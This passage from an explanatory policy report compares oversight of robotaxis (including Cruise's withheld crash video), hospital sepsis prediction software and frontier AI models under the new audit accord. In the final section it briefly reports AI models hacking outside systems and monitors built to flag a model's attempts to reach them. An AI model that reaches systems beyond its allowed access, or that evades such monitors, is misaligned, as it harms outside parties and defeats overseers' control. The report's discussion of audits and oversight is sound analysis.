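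The human death rate in "Driving to Safety" is also an average over all drivers, including drunk ones, while the UN rules and the British Act compare the system with a competent and careful driver. Drunk driving is involved in about 30% of American road deaths. Removing only those deaths would lower the rate to about 0.76 per 100 million miles. That would raise the distance a system must drive without a death, to show that it matches the human rate, to roughly 390 million miles. There is no agreed death rate for a competent and careful driver, and the draft UN guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard.

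### What the robotaxi record shows

Fleets are now far larger than 100 cars. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States at the end of 2025, according to CTV News. On Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, these would cover 275 million miles in about eight weeks. But the fleets belong to competing companies with different software, so one company's safe miles are not evidence that another's cars are safe. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest published record for a single system. Its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025.

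*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) takes human crash rates from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, counting only the kinds of road its cars used. It raises the human rate for minor injuries because people do not report all of them. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers. The 95% confidence interval was 39% to 99%, so a large improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. At 127 million miles, Waymo's own figures showed about 90% fewer such crashes and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

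Waymo employees wrote the study, which is a reason to look for another source. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, uses insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had two injury claims, both still open, where human drivers would have had 26. The gap was nearly as wide when the comparison was with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment. Insurance claims are useful here because the injured person usually files them, so the company cannot lower the count by reporting less.

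Both comparisons are imperfect. Robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt, and Waymo has driven mostly on city streets in places with mild weather. These differences could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain a reduction of 80% or more. Where and when they operate, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people than average human drivers would.

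The same 127 million miles are too few to show much about deaths. Two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars by the end of September 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell and was struck by another car. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have been involved in about 1.4 deaths over that distance. Two deaths are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a sixth of the human rate to five times the human rate.

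Other drivers seem to have caused both crashes, but excluding these crashes would make the comparison unfair to human drivers, whose total also includes deaths that someone else caused. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but it is harder to say how many fewer, because many fatal crashes happen at high speed on rural roads, where Waymo has little experience.

An average can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases in which Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus, at least five of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. Waymo then issued a recall. No child was hurt, so the violations did not affect the injury statistics. Waymo also keeps changing its software, as the recall required, so some of the evidence from its 127 million miles is about versions no longer in use.

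### How Cruise lost its permits

California also splits the decision between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run cars without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. Cruise, a San Francisco company controlled by General Motors, had both permissions by June 2022, though at first it could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of the city.

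On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected, and the fire department had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

In late September, Cruise reported that its cars had been in 65% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human ride-hailing drivers.

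On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, as it was designed to do in such a case. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

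An attentive human might not have avoided the first impact either, but would very probably not have driven on with a person under the car. Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, as it usually does. The experts working on the UN rules have not yet resolved this problem. In September 2026, Britain listed open questions about such emergency stops, including how to define a stop that reduces risk and how to assess the remaining danger.

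The next day Cruise's staff met the DMV. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that it had moved again. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play regulators the full recording, but a poor internet connection had interfered. The firm said the employees chose to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 people at the company already knew about. It blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no proof of a plan to deceive them.

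The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permission the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

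Cruise paid the commission $112,500 in 2024 and agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, because its crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

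### Approval that depends on the applicant's candour

Cruise's cars carried passengers for three weeks after the crash with the same software. For most of the first two weeks, Cruise knew the most important fact about the crash and the DMV did not. A regulator that relies on a company's reports always risks missing such facts, whether the company lies or merely keeps quiet, and Quinn Emanuel's finding about Cruise's intentions makes little difference to pedestrians' safety.

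Missing reports also undermine the statistics. A company that concealed one death could make a safety claim after 275 million miles that an honest count would not support until 435 million. More driving does not help, because the regulator doubts the company's reports rather than its cars.

The fines, about $2.1 million in total, were a weak deterrent on their own, at roughly 0.02 per cent of what General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits cost far more, but a company expects that loss only if it expects regulators to find out. They found out mainly because several agencies had dealt with the same crash and one of them told another. California's division of oversight between two regulators helped less than it might have, because both relied on Cruise's account of the crash.

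The British Act makes it a crime for the responsible companies to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier sentences if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. It also provides for independent inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The UN rules require recorders whose data an authority can read in a standard format. A recorder would have settled the argument about the video only if the DMV had known to ask for the part after the first stop. Authorities therefore also need sources that the company does not control, such as police reports, insurance claims and fire crews' logs. A rule requiring companies to hand over the complete recording of every injury crash within a day would probably have exposed the dragging before the end of that week.

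### The cost of waiting

Close to 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so a long approval process for safer driverless cars also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), another RAND study, uses a model to compare allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in most scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over 30 years, partly because cars in use improve faster than cars in a laboratory.

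It is hard to establish that a system is 10% safer than human drivers. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take more than 50 billion miles of driving, by the same method that gave 11 billion for a 20% improvement. A regulator who sets the bar at 10% is in practice accepting cars that may be somewhat worse than human drivers, and should say so. This objection has little force against Waymo in the cities where it operates, because its injury record is strong. It had much more force against Cruise, whose published comparisons covered a million miles and did not reveal a serious fault.

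The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on the size of the fleet. If Waymo's cars cause 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, its first 127 million miles saved about one life. Holding back a fleet of that size for a few months while someone checks a crash report would therefore lose very few lives, and suspending Cruise did not stop Waymo. Delay does more harm when it keeps a system with a good record from growing. The International Energy Agency expects between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis by 2035. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, even the smaller fleet would cover 11 billion miles in about four months, but any fault in its software would by then be in hundreds of thousands of cars. Regulators can limit both the deaths from delay and the harm from software faults by letting a fleet grow in steps, each dependent on injury figures they have checked against insurers' and police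 records.

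## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

When a hospital alarm fails to warn of sepsis, the failure leaves no record like the one police and insurers make of a driverless car's crash, even if the car's operator doesn't report it. The patient gets treatment later, and the staff may never learn that an earlier warning was possible.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The early signs also occur in many milder illnesses, so hospitals use software to search patients' records for dangerous combinations of signs.

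US hospitals began using the Epic Sepsis Model without prior authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The maker of another system, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, obtained FDA authorisation first.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic patient records systems to many American hospitals, and in 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside its records system. The model is a formula that combines weighted facts from the patient's record, such as vital signs, test results and drugs, into a score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

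*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's sepsis scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was only 0.63.

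With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%). Patients had sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). About seven in eight of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. Even correct alerts often added little because doctors had already started treatment. Of all patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

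Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had left out the analysis and tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This objection is weak if tuning means moving the alert threshold. Changing the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it cannot raise the AUC, which already takes every possible threshold into account.

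The dispute was also about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Hospitals usually assign those codes after a patient has left, so the codes can show who had sepsis but are a poor guide to when it began. Without the time of onset, it is hard to judge whether an alarm came early enough to be useful.

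In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that the original model's use of antibiotics as an input was another weakness. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. If the order raises the score, the model looks accurate in a test but gives the doctor no new information.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that independent tests of the original model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's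 ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Michigan had already paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations. The model may have become less accurate when the mix of patients changed, or the alerts may have been right but too numerous for an overstretched staff. As the deployment authority, the hospital could switch off the alerts without knowing which explanation was correct.

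### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the single formula, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the new version to its own patients. The new version performed better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the alarm at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

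| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | Flagged patients who have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

An alarm threshold that works at one hospital can be badly wrong at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer.

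The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new version gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm there caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

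For the cases the alarm caught, the median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. That is long enough to be useful, but staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. The study did not examine whether the alarm saved lives.

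### The same alarm where sepsis is common and where it is rare

How far staff can trust an alert depends partly on how common sepsis is among the patients the software monitors. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients at each of three sepsis rates. The first two rates are close to the lowest and highest at the four health systems, and the third is typical of patients who doctors already suspect have an infection.

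| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 120 | 980 | 11% |
| 700 (7%) | 420 | 930 | 31% |
| 2,200 (22%) | 1,320 | 780 | 63% |

In the first hospital, nurses respond to about eight false alerts for every correct one, and may start to ignore them. In the third setting most alerts are correct. The alarm is equally good at telling patients apart in all three, but where sepsis is rare there are fewer cases to find and more healthy patients to flag by mistake. In general, if the alarm catches a share s of cases and wrongly flags a share f of other patients, and a share r of all patients have sepsis, then:

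Share of alerts that are correct = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

A hospital can use this formula to adjust another hospital's result for its own rate of sepsis, but the adjustment works only if s and f are the same at both hospitals. At MetroHealth, the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis. Using those figures and Michigan's higher rate of sepsis, the formula predicts that 39% of flagged patients at Michigan will have sepsis. The true figure was 13%, because the alarm wrongly flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this kind of variation arises partly because specialist hospitals treat more complicated patients, and because sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

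### The study behind the Sepsis ImmunoScore

Prenosis, a Chicago company, designed the Sepsis ImmunoScore for a narrower group, patients whom a doctor already suspects of having an infection. The software combines up to 22 facts about a patient, including age, vital signs and blood tests, and assigns the patient to one of four risk bands. A doctor orders the score, much like a laboratory test. The software "is not an alert system", according to CLP Magazine's *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization*.

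*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues) describes the supporting study. Prenosis partly funded the study, and some of its employees helped write the paper. The developers trained the model on 2,366 patients and tested it on 393 others from the same hospitals and 698 from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Clinicians reviewed the test patients' records to decide who had sepsis. The AUC was 0.80 in the first group and 0.81 in the second. The table shows the results for the second group.

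| Risk band | Patients | Had or developed sepsis within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3%) | 0 |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (13%) | 3 |
| High | 276 | 101 (37%) | 24 |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (70%) | 6 |

The bands separate patients well, although the numbers are small. No one in the low band died, but the true death rate could be as high as 1.6%. The very high band had only 33 patients, so the true share with sepsis could be between 51% and 84%.

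Most of the 151 patients with sepsis already had it when doctors first assessed them. The score's AUC was 0.84 for recognising those patients and 0.76 for predicting the 52 cases that developed later. The evidence that the score gives early warning is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests.

Outside review improved the evidence for Prenosis's sepsis score. The company originally planned a single test group that included patients from the hospitals where it trained the model. At the FDA's direction, it put patients from other hospitals in a separate group, whose results are the best guide to how the score will perform at a new hospital.

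The ImmunoScore's AUC of 0.81 is lower than any the revised Epic model achieved, but the two were tested on different groups of patients, so the lower figure does not mean the ImmunoScore is worse. The Epic study included all arriving patients, and it is fairly easy to tell a patient with sepsis from one with a broken wrist. Bhargava and colleagues studied only patients with a suspected infection, who are much harder to tell apart.

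### What the FDA authorised

In April 2024 the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore through its De Novo route, which is for kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. The FDA (2024) concluded that the evidence, together with a set of continuing requirements, gave reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. The score is for emergency department or hospital patients when a doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Doctors should not rely on the score alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis, and it is not for monitoring how patients respond to treatment.

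These limits arise because the rarer a condition is, the smaller the share of flagged patients who have it. In the second test group, the score placed 82% of patients with sepsis and 34% of those without it in the high or very high band. About 40% of the patients in those two bands had sepsis. If a hospital ran the score on all its patients and only 2% had sepsis, fewer than 5% of those in the top two bands would have it, even if the software distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it just as well.

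The FDA also requires the maker to keep checking how the product performs in real use, look for the causes of any change, and tell users the current results. The label must describe the patients in the study and the situations in which the software may perform less well. No comparable order applied to the Epic model when hospitals adopted it.

Authorisation allowed Prenosis to sell the score but did not oblige any hospital to use it. A hospital still has to decide whether its patients resemble those in the study, who will see the score, and what staff should do when a patient is in the high band. It also has to make the blood tests available, because the software gives no result if certain measurements are missing. About 7% of potentially eligible patients in the study lacked those measurements. The study did not examine doctors' decisions, so it does not show that doctors who see the score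 treat patients better.

If a hospital finds that the risk bands do not fit its patients, it cannot adjust the model, because the authorisation does not allow local calibration. Each hospital can adapt the revised Epic model, but an accuracy figure from one hospital then applies to a version that another hospital does not have.

The FDA's decision also made clearance easier for later products, because their makers can now show that a product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In May 2026 Bayesian Health, an American company, announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor, which the company described as the first to monitor patients continuously. In September the company announced that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay hospitals extra for using it. The payment gives hospitals a financial reason to adopt the monitor but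 does not show how well it will work on their patients.

### Which software counts as a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must work with ordinary medical information, such as a single test result. It must support a health professional's decision or recommend options. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

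There is a reasonable case for this exemption. Software that lists the recommended treatments for high blood pressure works much like a reference book, and a doctor has time to disagree with it. Requiring authorisation for every such program would be slow and expensive and would prevent few injuries.

Sepsis alarms are different because staff have to act quickly. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, gives software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Such software fails the third or fourth condition because it produces a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision. The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse when people have little time to think. Staff may follow a wrong alert or overlook a sick patient because no alert came.

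The new guidance is more lenient about some risk scores. In 2022 the FDA said it should regulate software that gives a risk score for a condition, according to MedTech Dive. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules if a single output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A score for a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours does not. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

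Some cases remain unclear. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) reports a public briefing in March at which an official said that some alerts may be exempt and that not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails the fourth condition. A sepsis score shown in a list with the reasons beside it might therefore have a better claim to exemption than the same score with an alarm.

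The guidance is not legally binding, and hundreds of hospitals continued to use Epic's alarms despite the FDA's 2022 position. The legal test for exemption is whether a professional can check the software's reasoning, regardless of how often the software is right. An inaccurate program can therefore be exempt, and nobody outside the company has to measure its errors before hospitals use it.

### Updates agreed in advance

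A maker that retrains an authorised model must normally submit a new application to the FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results the new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The maker can then release any update that stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests, without a new application.

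For a sepsis score, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent patients with the same 22 inputs, if the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one at several hospitals that supplied no training data. The plan would not cover a version for children, because that would be a new use. A plan could also set rules for adjusting the risk bands to each hospital, which the ImmunoScore's current authorisation rules out.

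This gives the authority more control than full quality assurance under EU machinery law, because the FDA agrees to the tests in advance, although the maker still runs them. As with the press camera, reusing the same test cases risks tuning the model to the test, and after a few years the patients in them may no longer resemble those in hospital. A good plan therefore needs a supply of new test cases. The FDA cleared IntelliSep, a blood test for sepsis risk, in November 2025 without authorising such a plan, according to the agency's entry for the product.

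### Should local validation be compulsory?

Local validation means a hospital tests a model on its own patients before relying on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this for the Epic model and note that health systems commonly install such tools without it. Their results strongly support making local validation compulsory. Even a manager who corrected for the rate of sepsis would have expected 39% of flagged patients at Michigan to have sepsis, three times the true share. Epic's reply to the 2021 study also supports compulsory validation, because a model that needs tuning at each hospital needs testing there too. According to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Singh wanted more regulatory oversight and more open-source models that hospitals can easily test and turn off if they are not useful.

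A legal duty to test these alarms would be hardest on small hospitals. Suppose one admits 2,000 patients a year and 40 of them develop sepsis. If the alarm catches 24 of the 40, the hospital would estimate that it detects 60% of cases, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 75%. A year of testing would hardly distinguish a good alarm from a poor one. The hospital would also need staff who can decide which patients really had sepsis, which Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about. If it could not afford the testing, it might give up the alarm and go back to simple scoring rules, which Wong, Currey and colleagues consider less accurate than the revised model.

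Testing takes time, and if the alarm works, patients lose its benefit in the meantime. But switching the alerts on immediately makes the alarm's accuracy harder to measure later. Staff who see an alert may order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to identify sepsis, so the alerts can inflate the alarm's measured accuracy. A hospital can avoid this problem by first running the model for a few months without showing anyone the scores.

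False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cases because most patients do not have sepsis. If the small hospital's alarm wrongly flags 196 of the 1,960 patients without sepsis, the true false-alarm rate is very probably between 9% and 11%. Even a small hospital can therefore find out fairly quickly how many false alerts its nurses would face. A sensible rule would require every hospital to run the model silently first and count the false alarms. It would also have groups of similar hospitals pool their sepsis cases to estimate how many the model misses. Large hospitals have enough cases to measure both themselves, and they should, because results differed so widely between Michigan and MetroHealth.

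## Frontier AI models and outside auditors

A hospital that doubts a sepsis alarm can run it silently on its own patients before any nurse sees an alert. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, has no single place of use where someone could do the same. One model may write software, answer medical questions and operate computers for millions of people. The company that builds the model is usually also its main assessor and decides when to release it. Government institutes and private evaluators increasingly examine these models, but most can only advise.

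### Who can stop a release

No government in the table below approves frontier models one by one, as aviation authorities do with aircraft designs.

| Place | What a developer must do | Who has a specific power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nothing before release; government testing is voluntary | Nobody |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
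| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Nobody; the state can seek fines |
| European Union | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | The European Commission, usually after release |
| Britain | Nothing before release; government testing is voluntary | Nobody |

American federal agencies test models by agreement with the developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order in June added a 30-day window for national security agencies to examine the models most capable of cyberattacks. Developers take part voluntarily, and the agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech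 Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish it. The government has good reason to keep some test results secret, since attackers could use them to learn what a model can do. But it could publish the procedure, including what happens after a bad result, without revealing anything about a particular model.

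California's law has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

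California and New York both considered stricter laws than the ones they enacted. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor signed the bill only on condition that the legislature bring it closer to the law California enacted, and the resulting changes removed the ban. New York kept a reporting deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than California's. Even these weaker laws may not last, because a presidential order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court.

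The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, separate from its rules for safety components, and the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

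Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the public will usually have it before the Commission acts.

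Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test each model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that employs its own researchers, tests many leading models before release. It is not a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement and decide themselves whether to release a model.

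Authorities can still stop a service under general laws, but on grounds other than the kind of model safety this section covers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord is about a page long and describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

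- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company corrects the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

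The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu recounts. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish.

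The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards have to exist. They could use that month to tell a company that its draft is too weak. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking its own work, which independent assessment is meant to avoid.

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. This is narrower than the role described in the White House statement, which, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". For example, the auditor might confirm that a program meant to flag any attempt by a model to reach an outside system catches 95% of staged attempts. That would show how well the control works, but not whether the model should be on sale, which also depends on how often it makes such attempts and what the missed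 ones could do.

Neither the accord, as Mascellino describes it, nor the December timetable lists anything a company must show its auditor. The auditor reports to the board committee, and neither text mentions a right to publish findings or delay a release. Unless the companies agree to further terms, each will settle these matters in its own contract with its auditor.

Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) objects that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This criticism seems right. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) adds that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. That is true of the accord, but the task force told developers in October to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Trump has also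 said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Even so, the accord could do some good. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Managers can ignore an employee's warning without their directors hearing of it, but they would find it harder to ignore a written report from an outside firm to independent directors, who might later have to explain in court why they did nothing.

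### A proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by a large group of researchers in January 2026, had already described such an auditor's work in much more detail (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

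They would also cover the whole company, not just its released products. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, during which it could damage the company's own systems or reach someone else's. Testing the released version would not reveal this.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Unlike the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, they do not correspond to failure probabilities.

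| Level | What the auditors can support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
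| 3 | Conclusions about the full range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | As level 3, and auditors can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In the Cruise case, a level 1 auditor who relied on the company's account of the crash could have missed the dragging, as California's regulators did at first. Only a level 4 auditor could rule out such an omission. Nobody yet knows how to carry out a level 4 audit of an AI developer, so for now readers of an audit report have to assume that the company answered honestly.

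Depending on the level, auditors might need to see the model's internals, how the company trained it, how it uses its computing power and what its committees decided. They might also interview staff. Developers worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. This could work for routine records, but if the developer's own model wrote the summary, the auditor would be relying on the system being audited.

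Auditors would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version that states the scope, the assurance level and the reasons for the conclusions. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the findings. Such a report could inform decisions by insurers, customers or governments, but it would not be a licence to release the model.

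### Paid by the company they examine

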